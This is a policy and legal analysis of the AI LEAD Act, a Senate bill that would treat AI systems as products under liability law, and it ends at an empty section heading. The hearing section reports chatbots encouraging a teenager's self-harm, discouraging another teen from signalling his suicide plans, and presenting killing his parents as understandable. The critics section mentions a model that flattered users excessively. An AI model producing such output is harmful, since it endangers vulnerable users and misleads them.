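# The AI LEAD Act: a proposed federal right to sue AI developers and deployers under product liability law

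## Why the bill was written, and the case its supporters make

The AI LEAD Act is a United States Senate bill that would let people sue the makers of artificial intelligence systems, and in some cases the companies that use them, under product liability law. That law makes those who make or sell a product pay for the harm its defects cause. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal cause of action, or legal ground for a lawsuit, for harm from those systems. Its full name is the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act. Its sponsors are Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who chairs that committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism.

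Durbin introduced the bill as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee (Congressional Record, 2025). BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists no action after that. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026, with no companion in the House. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a page from a service that tracks how bills affect household finances, shows that Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined as cosponsors on 18 March 2026, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined a day later. Including Hawley, the bill has four cosponsors, which matches the count in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* from FYI, a science-policy news service.

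The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026, which CBS News, in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026), described as Democratic. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a separate bill on hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That bill would make the agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. Hawley's sponsorship is weak evidence of wider Republican support, because his call for AI regulation is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

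### The law the bill borrows from

Product liability has two main standards. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took all possible care. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024) ties the growth of both to new technology. In the nineteenth century, injured people could normally sue only a party with whom they had a contract, so a driver hurt by a faulty car had no claim against the factory. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, ended that restriction and let drivers and even pedestrians sue manufacturers for negligence. Strict liability followed mid-century, with mass production. Judges reasoned that consumers could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside a factory, while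 manufacturers could test their goods and either insure against losses or spread them across their prices.

The legal standard depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in making one copy of a product; Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is in the blueprint, so every copy has it. Failure to warn means not giving adequate instructions or warnings about a risk the maker knew of or should have foreseen. Courts apply strict liability most readily to manufacturing defects. For design defects, most courts ask the jury to weigh the design's benefits against its risks, which is close to a negligence test. A more demanding test requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that would have reduced the harm. The third *Restatement of Torts*,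 an influential but non-binding summary of the law, adopted that test in 1998, though Sharkey notes that the test has not spread widely. Complaints about AI systems will mostly concern design and warnings, because copies of a program are identical.

Nearly all product liability law is state law. State judges developed it case by case, and state legislatures have amended it, but Congress has never passed a general product liability statute. Federal courts do hear product cases, mainly when the parties come from different states, but since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* they have had to apply a state's rules. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm publication, the bill's drafters based it in part on a model state products liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of conservative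 state legislators and businesses. That is an unusual source for a bill whose lead sponsor is a Democrat and former trial lawyer.

For software, the first question is whether product liability applies at all. Courts have long separated products from services. Sharkey explains that they first did so to keep strict liability away from professionals whose work depends on judgment, such as physicians, accountants and architects. Many judges also expected a product to be a physical object. Information doesn't fit neatly into either category. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had become severely ill after using it to forage. Earlier courts had allowed such claims over aeronautical charts, but the *Winter* court likened a chart to a physical product and treated the book as thought and expression.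 A chatbot's answer could plausibly be classed as either.

Suits against social media companies have produced the same uncertainty. A California state court refused to treat the platforms as products, partly because no two users have the same experience of them. A federal court in California examined the platforms function by function and found features such as endless feeds similar enough to tangible goods to count as products. Sharkey wants courts to drop the tangibility test and ask whether a mass-produced technology exposes the public to widespread harm. By that measure, ChatGPT is a product, while a system tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service. Durbin and Hawley's bill would settle the question by defining every AI system as a "covered product".

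### The September 2025 hearing

Durbin announced the bill at a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on 16 September 2025, before he introduced it. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Three parents, each of whom was suing an AI company, testified under oath. Their testimony is one side's account of contested cases, and nobody from the industry answered it there. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and that none had come.

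A mother from East Texas, appearing as Jane Doe, spoke about her teenage son, who has autism. In 2023 he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. The app store rated it as suitable from age 12. Within months he had withdrawn from the family, lost 20 pounds and begun to harm himself. Doe later found chatbot messages that encouraged self-harm, turned sexual, and presented killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family had used parental controls and kept him off social media. He survived, and at the time of the hearing he had spent six months in residential care under constant monitoring.

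Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, testified about her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. He had spent his last months talking with Character.AI chatbots that posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he wrote about suicidal thoughts, the chatbots never directed him to a person for help. She also said the company was withholding his final messages from her, claiming they were trade secrets.

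The third parent was Matthew Raine of Orange County, California, whose son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework. By Raine's account, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, about six times as often as Adam did. When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT's reply discouraged it. Raine accused OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, of compressing months of safety testing for that version, GPT-4o, into one week to beat competitors to market. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that, according to Raine's written statement, ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but the conversations had then continued. Raine responded to the suggestion that nothing better was possible with what is, in legal terms, an argument about a reasonable alternative design. He said ChatGPT already shuts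 down some politically sensitive topics, so OpenAI could have made it do the same for suicide.

Doe also testified about contract terms. She said Character.AI had forced her case into arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court, under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company then declined to take part in the arbitration it had demanded. Hawley later described the $100 as an offer, and she agreed, but her opening statement described a cap, which is harsher because a family can turn down an offer. The bill would make such terms unenforceable.

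The witnesses mostly asked for rules that apply before a product reaches children. Doe wanted safety testing, outside certification and the right to a court hearing. Garcia wanted age verification to keep under-18s off chatbots. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, included liability in a list of requests that began with age checks. The testimony is strong evidence that something went wrong, but it supports Durbin's remedy less directly.

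### The argument for lawsuits

Durbin defended that remedy on grounds of speed and money. He told the hearing that giving victims a day in court was the quickest solution, adding, "as a former trial lawyer, that gets their attention in a hurry." He compared the fight to his long campaign against tobacco companies, during which, by his figures, tobacco use among schoolchildren fell from 25 per cent to under 5 per cent. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because he also credited other measures, including the ban on smoking in aircraft, and his figures don't show how much of the decline was due to lawsuits.

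In their one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors write that AI companies often prefer a quick launch to a safe design, and that society pays for the consequences. If the company has to pay instead, finding a fault before release becomes cheaper than leaving it in. The sponsors stress that the bill prescribes no particular steps in development, so each company could decide how to make its product safe.

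Sharkey's essay, which predates the bill by a year, offers the best support for this reasoning. Regulators facing a new technology know too little to write good safety standards, and may do damage by guessing. A court can wait until harm has occurred and then ask whether the maker could have avoided it at reasonable cost. Lawsuits also reveal new information. Sharkey quotes the Supreme Court's observation that suits under state law uncover unknown drug hazards, even after the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed a drug. Drug makers face both that review and lawsuits. Sharkey wants the same combination for AI, with liability as a stopgap until regulators have learned enough, but Durbin and Hawley's bill provides for liability without regulatory review.

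Senator Josh Hawley made a simpler argument, that the law should treat AI like other products. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he noted that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" On this view, anyone who wants an exemption for software has to justify it. Senator Richard Blumenthal had made a similar comparison at the hearing in response to companies that blame parents, saying that if a car's brakes are defective, the crash is not the driver's fault. The toy car comparison is imperfect because a toy car breaks in much the same way whoever is holding it, while a chatbot's output depends on what the user types. The California state court had a similar difference in mind when it declined to call social media platforms products.

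The sponsors' announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, quotes Adam Billen, vice president of public policy at the advocacy group Encode AI. Billen called it "a critical mistake" to have protected social media companies from the start through Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He pointed out that some of those companies now build advanced AI. The argument is mainly about timing, because protections are hard to withdraw once a rich industry depends on them. Blumenthal had given an example at the hearing, his Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 and then failed in the House. He blamed its failure there on lobbying by large technology companies.

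The Center for Humane Technology, in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, claimed that consumers have "no clear path to accountability" when AI products cause harm. It would be wrong to say they have no path at all, because all three parents had already sued under existing law, and Garcia reported that the judge in her case had so far rejected the company's free-speech defence. The claim holds up much better if it means that the outcome is hard to predict. A family could not know whether a court would accept that a chatbot is a product, whether a neighbouring state's courts would agree, or whether an arbitration clause would keep the case out of court. The bill's sponsors make the same complaint on behalf of business. In its findings, they blame "unpredictable allocations of liability" for financial harm to whole industries, especially small businesses, and promise developers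 more certainty. That promise is hard to reconcile with their decision to let states enact stronger protections.

### Who endorsed it

Twelve organisations endorsed the bill at its introduction. One of them, the American Association for Justice, represents trial lawyers who act for injured people. Its members would bring the new cases, and the bill would allow successful claimants to recover attorney fees. Two other endorsers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, already litigate in this field. The Tech Justice Law Project takes credit for the first wrongful-death suits over AI products that harmed young people, and says the bill builds on testimony from its clients. People who would use the law therefore contributed to the evidence for it, which is common in Congress.

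The child-safety groups are Fairplay for Kids, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Parents RISE! and ParentsSOS. Their interest is in child safety, over which they had fought social media companies for years. In the National Center's *NCOSE Supports A.I. LEAD Act to Confront AI Harms* (2025), executive director Haley McNamara praised the sponsors for treating AI as "a product, not a service" and said that car makers and medical device companies thrive under product liability. Their success shows that an industry can live with such suits, but not how many products the suits kept off the market. The remaining advocacy groups are Encode AI, Issue One, The Human Line Project and the Transparency Coalition.

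Bria AI, which sells image-generation models, is the only AI company among the twelve endorsers, and none of the large chatbot developers joined it. A small company that markets itself on responsible development stands to gain from rules that burden less careful rivals more. Vered Horesh, its chief AI strategy officer, said the bill's greatest value was in "moving beyond punishment after the fact" and in clear standards for responsible development. But the bill consists almost entirely of liability after the fact, and its sponsors promote its lack of prescribed steps as a strength.

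### A bill about more than children

The publicity for the bill was mostly about children. Durbin's statement opens with protecting children online, Hawley's example is a toy, and the only specific harm in the findings is the death of "multiple teenagers" after exploitation by a chatbot. The operative text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is far broader. It defines an AI system as any software or tool that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions toward a set objective. The system may use machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods", and these may change over time or stay fixed. Read literally, the definition covers a bank's credit-scoring formula, a hospital's scheduling program, a satellite navigation unit and probably some spreadsheets. The definition of harm is also broad, covering damage to property, finances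 and reputation as well as physical and psychological injury.

The sponsors were open about the bill's breadth. Hawley spoke of "any consumer", Durbin of "kids and adults", and the findings mention harm to businesses. The Center for Humane Technology welcomed the breadth and hoped the bill would cover bad medical, legal and financial advice, as well as economic damage from automated decisions. There is a reasonable argument for drafting the bill this way, since an adult who loses a home to a faulty automated decision has as good a claim to compensation as a teenager's parents do. But every case at the hearing concerned a minor and a chatbot, which supports a different argument. Hawley had a narrower bill for that problem, the GUARD Act with Blumenthal, which Steptoe summarises as requiring age verification and disclosures from AI chatbots.

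Only a few lines in the AI LEAD Act's liability rules single out minors. When a developer has failed to warn of a danger, a court would presume that the danger is not obvious to a user under 18. A child's deadline for suing would not start to run until adulthood. The other rules would apply equally to Character.AI and to a maker of credit-scoring software.

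## What the bill would let people sue for

The AI LEAD Act would treat nearly all decision-making software as a product, so a company could no longer defeat a lawsuit by arguing that it sells a service. An injured person would still have to prove that something was wrong with the product and that it caused harm the bill covers.

### Design and harm

Language models pick up abilities and habits from their training text that no developer wrote into them. The U.S. Senate text therefore counts "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product" as part of the design. Design also includes the choice of training data, as well as training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). A developer could not argue that a chatbot's habit of encouraging self-harm was separate from its design, and a claimant could challenge the decisions behind the habit,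 such as shortening a round of testing. Developers would not be liable for every unexpected behavior, though, because the bill's main tests for design and warnings cover only risks they could have foreseen.

The bill's broad list of harms includes financial and reputational injury, which product liability law mostly leaves to other branches of law. It also covers mental anguish, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find "highly offensive". Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who wrote about the bill for the Drug and Device Law blog, asks what behavioural distortion is and how anyone would prove it. It is also unclear whether "highly offensive" applies only to the distortion, in which case any emotional distress counts, however slight, or to the whole phrase, which would exclude ordinary distress. Relatives could also recover for losses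 caused by a family member's injury, such as the loss of that person's companionship.

### The four grounds for suing a developer

Section 101 gives a claimant four ways to win. For each, the claimant must prove that the claim is more likely true than not, and that the fault or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

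A claimant alleging negligent design must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and must identify a reasonable alternative design that was possible when the developer sold or distributed the system. Leaving out that safer design must have made the system "not reasonably safe". In a case against a chatbot maker, the alternative might be a version that ends the conversation when a user describes a plan for suicide. An expert would probably have to testify that the developer could have built that version at the time without cutting off too many harmless conversations. The bill's wording follows the third *Restatement of Torts*. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015), an article in a defence lawyers' journal, calls the alternative design requirement the *Restatement*'s most notable and controversial feature.

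The bill ties design claims to the time of "sale or distribution" and warning claims to the time the product "left the developer's control". This assumes a single moment of sale, as with a toaster. But most chatbots change with every update and run on their developers' own computers, so they arguably never leave the developer's control.

A claimant would not have to show that a safer alternative design was available if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson point out that the bill does not define the phrase. The *Restatement*'s commentary uses it for products so dangerous and of so little use that the maker can be liable even if no safer version exists, such as an exploding novelty cigar. A sexual role-play chatbot marketed to 12-year-olds might qualify, but a general-purpose assistant almost certainly would not.

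The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of a specific flaw. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and must not be solely the result of other causes. Lanphear reasonably objects that "ordinarily" means little for a large model, whose output varies with its training data, its safeguards and the user's prompt. Lanphear also argues that the clause goes further than state law, which usually makes claimants rule out other reasonable causes. But the clause copies section 3 of the *Restatement* almost word for word, so it is less novel than that argument suggests. The bigger difficulty is that the bill does not excuse a claimant who relies on the inference from proving an alternative design, which is hard to do when nobody has identified the flaw.

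A system that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation would be defective as a matter of law with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. Obeying the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favour, and a court could still find a defect. The clause is not limited to federal rules, so a state law on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users could supply the standard. Even if a violation established a defect, the claimant would have to prove causation and, as the negligence grounds are worded, a lack of reasonable care.

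The second ground is failure to warn. The claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time, and that a reasonable warning would have reduced it. Developers need not warn of dangers that are "open and obvious" to an ordinary user. The bill creates a presumption that dangers are not open and obvious to users under 18. A developer could presumably try to rebut it, for instance with evidence that a particular 17-year-old understood the risk.

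A claimant could also sue over a broken express warranty, which is a specific promise or factual statement about the product. If a company advertises that its app blocks sexual content for minors and the app does not, the company would be liable for the resulting harm even if it had been careful. The claimant would not have to prove that they relied on the advertisement.

The fourth ground, strict liability, is the hardest to interpret. It would apply to a system in an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition", a term the bill never defines. The developer could be liable for harm from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, even without a contract with the injured person, but would have a defence if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. Lanphear notes that most states sort strict liability by type of defect, while this ground puts all defects into one category. The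 bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

The bill also leaves unclear whether strict liability claims about a design would require proof of an alternative design. Read literally, it applies that requirement only to design claims "as described in subsection (a)(1)", the negligence ground, while strict liability is in subsection (a)(4). A lawyer could then present the same flaw as a defective condition and avoid proving either carelessness or a safer design. Few claimants would then use the negligence ground, and courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes one of its main provisions pointless. Developers would add that the requirement applies to suits alleging that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase that comes from the strict liability ground. The literal reading would also disadvantage claimants, because the inference of defect and the rules on safety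 laws refer only to the negligence grounds and so would not apply in a strict liability case. Until the sponsors amend those cross-references, it will remain uncertain how hard a design case would be to prove.

### When a deployer would pay

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for others. This definition covers a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications and, if read literally, a teenager who uses a chatbot.

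Under section 102, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and so causes harm. Carelessness alone is not enough, so patients harmed because a hospital trusted a diagnostic system without checking the results would have to sue the hospital under state law. A use that the developer intended never counts as modification or misuse. If the developer has not specified an intended use, a court would infer one from the target market and how the system was distributed. A company that sells its model as suitable for everything would therefore struggle to blame a customer for any particular use.

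If the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, section 302 allows a court to hold even an innocent deployer liable for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal fees, though a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. If the developer is a party to the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that asks, unless that deployer modified or misused the system. If both companies are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable" for its own portion of the harm. This wording is close to a contradiction, because joint and several liability normally lets the claimant collect the whole sum from either company.

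Title IV would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making their AI systems available there. The US Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer without one from deploying in the country. An agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but under the bill's wording, appointing one would not amount to accepting a US court's jurisdiction. It also would not give claimants any power over the developer's assets abroad.

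### Where the wording came from

Leake & Andersson report that the bill draws on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which is correct about the vocabulary. ALEC's *Product Liability Act* dates from 1995, and the council's board last approved it in 2018. Its definitions of "claimant", "express warranty" and "person" are nearly identical to the bill's. Its rules on warnings are also close to the bill's, apart from the presumption for minors, and its section on retailers resembles the bill's rule that makes a deployer liable in place of an absent developer. But the two texts often differ on the points that decide who wins, and where they do, the bill's version is nearly always better for the claimant.

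| Issue | AI LEAD Act | ALEC model act |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative design | Must reduce a foreseeable risk; not required if the design is manifestly unreasonable | Must also leave the product's usefulness and appeal largely intact; no exception |
| Emotional harm without physical injury | Covered | Excluded |
| Purely commercial loss | Financial injury covered | Excluded |
| Express warranty | No need to prove reliance | Claimant must have relied on it |
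| Unforeseeable modification | Defeats strict liability only if it is the sole cause | Defeats the claim if it is one cause |
| Other legal claims | State claims survive | The act replaces them |

The ALEC act also defines a product as an object or substance in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which excludes software. So readers can infer little about how businesses would fare under the bill from its partly conservative origins.

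Lanphear thinks the bill more closely resembles the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which also treats software as a product and can hold companies along the supply chain liable. Under the directive, a product that breaks a safety rule is presumed defective, while under the bill the violation would be enough to prove a defect. The directive is narrower on harm, since it covers medically recognised psychological damage but not financial loss on its own. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

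### Waivers, caps and arbitration

Section 201 would prohibit and make unenforceable any contract language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm from an AI system. The sponsors' section-by-section summary confirms that the rule covers both developers' contracts with deployers and the terms and conditions that consumers accept. A $100 cap like the one Jane Doe described would almost certainly fail. A cap negotiated between two large companies might survive, because the bill bars only unreasonable limits on liability.

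Arbitration clauses are a harder case because the bill never mentions arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate, even for claims under federal statutes, unless Congress has commanded otherwise. The leading case on what counts as such a command is the US Supreme Court's *CompuCredit Corp. v. Greenwood* (2012). Credit card customers had sued under a consumer law that voided any waiver of "any right of the consumer", required companies to tell customers "You have a right to sue", and referred to class actions and courts. The Court still sent the customers to arbitration. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that statutes routinely describe claims as court cases without creating a right to begin in court, so a customer who agrees to arbitrate waives no right under the statute.

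By that reasoning, the bill's ban on waiving "any right" would not affect arbitration clauses. The ban on proscribing "any forum" is much stronger, and the consumer law in *CompuCredit* had no such ban. An arbitration clause forbids the customer to use the courts, which are a forum, and a class-action waiver forbids a procedure. A company would reply that the phrase concerns only clauses that choose one court over another. But Scalia argued in *CompuCredit* that if a contract may narrow many courts down to one, it may also send the dispute to an arbitrator first. By the same logic, a statute that forbids contracts to narrow the choice of forum should cover arbitration clauses as well as clauses that choose a court.

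The companies' argument is that Congress usually speaks more plainly when it overrides the Arbitration Act. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), reproduced by FindLaw, the Court observed that Congress "knows exactly how" to do so. Four years later, Congress did it for sexual harassment and assault disputes. Under *117th Congress Public Law 90*, "no predispute arbitration agreement" is valid or enforceable in such a case if the person bringing it objects. Durbin and Hawley could have used that wording in their bill but chose different language. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, however, concurring in *CompuCredit*, did not read the decision as requiring Congress to be so explicit.

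The claimant has the better reading of section 201, but the Supreme Court has favoured arbitration for decades and could well disagree. In a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, Linda Lipsen of the American Association for Justice promised victims a hearing "in front of a judge and jury", which assumes that the claimant's reading will prevail. Even if it does, winning the argument could take years, because a company can appeal immediately when a court refuses to order arbitration. Doe's written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) describes Character.AI warning her family of this. Adding one sentence to the bill, modelled on the 2022 law, would remove the doubt about section 201.

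### Who could sue, and for what

Section 301 would let individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. They could seek damages, restitution, attorney fees and an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount for them.

Businesses seem to be missing from section 301's list of who can sue. The section lists only individuals and provides damages "on behalf of individuals", even though section 101 is headed "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer", the findings mention harm to businesses, and the definition of "claimant" covers any person, including a corporation. The sponsors' one-page summary is also inconsistent, referring first to "private actors" and then to individuals and classes of individuals. In 2012 the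 Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act, to mean only human beings. Under the bill as written, a small firm that lost money to faulty accounting software would probably have no claim of its own.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict. States could enact stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency", and claimants could bring state claims alongside the federal one.

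The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the lawsuit is filed on or after that date. Congress can generally make civil laws retroactive if it does so explicitly, as section 501 does. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* still raises due process and fairness concerns. Section 201 is less certain to cancel contract terms that customers accepted before the bill became law, because section 501 mentions earlier harm and conduct but not contracts.

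### An example: a companion app and a 15-year-old

Suppose a child born on 1 March 2010 uses a companion app that one company built on another company's language model. On 1 March 2025 the child, now 15, is seriously injured after the app encourages self-harm, and the family learns the same day what happened and why. The app's terms require arbitration. Congress passes the bill in 2027, and the family sues.

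The model company is a developer, so the family could sue it over the training data it chose or for failing to build in protections for minors. It would probably argue that the app company gave the chatbot its personality and marketed it to teenagers. That defence is weak if the model's licence allowed companion apps, because the app was then an intended use. If the licence prohibited them, the app company may have misused the model and would then be liable as a developer. The model company might still face strict liability, which covers misuse it could have foreseen.

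The app company would say that it is only a deployer, made no unauthorised changes, and is entitled to dismissal because the model company is in court and can pay. The family's best answer is that the app is itself an AI system, since the bill's definition includes any "application" that facilitates decisions and allows one system to contain another. The company that coded the app is then its developer. On that reading, the family could use all four grounds:

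- **Negligent design:** the app could have stopped the role-play and shown a crisis line.
- **Failure to warn:** the app never said that long conversations could worsen suicidal thoughts, and the court would presume that a 15-year-old did not find this obvious.
- **Express warranty:** the company advertised a specific protection for minors that did not work.
- **Strict liability:** the app was dangerously defective, whatever care the company took.

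If the model company were bankrupt, the app company might have to pay its share as well.

In practice, the family would first have to deal with the arbitration clause. If section 201 did not block it, they would have to rely on present law, under which minors can usually disaffirm, or cancel, their contracts, though results have been mixed. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a federal case in which the court held that a minor's letter cancelling "all contracts" did not specifically challenge the provision letting the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. Vedder Price's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors* covers a February 2026 ruling that two parents and their daughter had agreed to arbitrate by creating accounts with Roblox, a gaming company. But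 Mealey's' *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a Texas judge let a minor's claims against Character.AI's maker proceed after the plaintiff reported that an arbitrator had found the claims outside the clause.

The deadline is four years from the day the claimant discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For the child, the four years start at 18, on 1 March 2028, and end on 1 March 2032, though a parent could sue earlier as the child's legal representative. The parents' own claims, such as for the loss of their child's companionship, get no extension. They expire on 1 March 2029, even if Congress has not passed the bill by then. The bill does not specify what happens to the longer deadline if the child has died, as happened in two of the three families who testified.

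## What free-market groups and industry lawyers object to

Few critics have written about the AI LEAD Act itself. The libertarian magazine Reason attacked it in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (October 2025) and *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (early 2026). The second article quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology. Lanphear, the Reed Smith lawyer, examined the bill clause by clause.

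Other critics were writing about the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, the same month she cosponsored S. 2937. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, one section of her draft would let private parties and attorneys general sue on the same four grounds as S. 2937. Cato and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) both object to that section, and their objections also apply to Durbin and Hawley's bill.

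### Where the industry stands

The main technology and business lobbies (NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce) appear to have published nothing on S. 2937, and no large AI developer appears to have commented on it. They may be silent because they expect the bill to fail, as Lanphear and Reason do.

Their positions on other bills suggest what they would say. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) opposes strict liability for chatbots and argues that courts should ask whether the company was negligent or fraudulent. The AI LEAD Act's first two grounds require a lack of reasonable care, so NetChoice would presumably object most to the fourth. In June 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) called for federal leadership on AI, and TechNet's *Statement on Release of Draft Bipartisan AI Legislative Framework*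 called for national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The AI LEAD Act would not end that patchwork, because states could still pass stricter laws.

The developers disagree among themselves. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a disaster. OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend Hawley's September 2026 hearing on AI agents. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which does not commit OpenAI to any position on liability.

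### Unpredictable models

Cato argues that training a model is unlike designing a car because the same prompt can produce different answers and developers cannot fully know in advance what a model will do. NetChoice similarly contrasted AI with a brake pad, which stays the same after manufacture and fails in predictable ways. Cato adds that some harms emerge only after release, citing an OpenAI model that flattered users excessively until they complained and the company corrected it.

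Durbin and Hawley anticipated part of this argument. Their bill counts unexpected behaviours as part of the design but limits the negligence grounds to foreseeable risks. A model that is unpredictable in one conversation can also be quite predictable over thousands. A drug company cannot tell which patient will react badly, but it can estimate from trials how many will. A developer can likewise run a conversation about suicide many times and count the dangerous replies. Cato's example partly supports the sponsors, because once users had complained, OpenAI knew about the fault and could fix it. Anyone harmed by the same fault in a later model would have a strong case.

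The objection is much stronger against strict liability. In that part of the U.S. Senate text, "reasonably foreseeable" describes how people use or misuse the system, and the danger itself need not be foreseeable. A developer could therefore owe damages for a failure that no test would have revealed, as long as the user was doing something ordinary. Many states let a manufacturer defend a design by showing that nobody could have known of the danger at the time, but the bill's strict liability ground has no such defence. Limiting that ground to foreseeable risks would answer most of Cato's complaint, though it would bring strict liability closer to negligence.

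### Users' choices and the gun comparison

Reason argues that people who misuse a tool should be held responsible for the result. It adds that almost any product can be used maliciously, and that Hawley would surely refuse to make gun manufacturers pay for murders. Cato similarly objects to holding developers responsible for "their users' choices".

Reason overstates the bill's reach when it describes developers as liable whenever a user's application of AI "causes harm". A claimant would also have to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect. The gun comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a special statute protects gun makers. The 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Before then, cities and victims brought such suits under ordinary state law, though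 courts dismissed many of them. Gun makers can still be sued over a defective design, unless the shooting was a criminal act. AI developers have no equivalent statute, and Reason would need to explain why they deserve one.

The comparison also doesn't fit the cases that led to the bill. The teenagers at the centre of the September 2025 hearing were harmed themselves and were not using chatbots to attack anyone. Their parents complained about what the chatbots wrote. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that developers have exclusive control over design and are best placed to prevent harm.

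Reason's objection is stronger when a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write scam emails or break into a computer. Such misuse is foreseeable, and the bill does not specify when a user's crime relieves the developer of responsibility. Courts would have to decide case by case whether the model was defective and whether the defect was a close enough cause of the harm. Hawley chose a more demanding standard for his later bill on hacking by AI agents, which Roll Call described as making companies liable for "reckless design". The AI LEAD Act also has no rule that reduces damages when injured people are partly at fault. Most states have such a rule, and adding one would address Cato's point about users' choices without excusing a defective product.

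### AlphaFold and small firms

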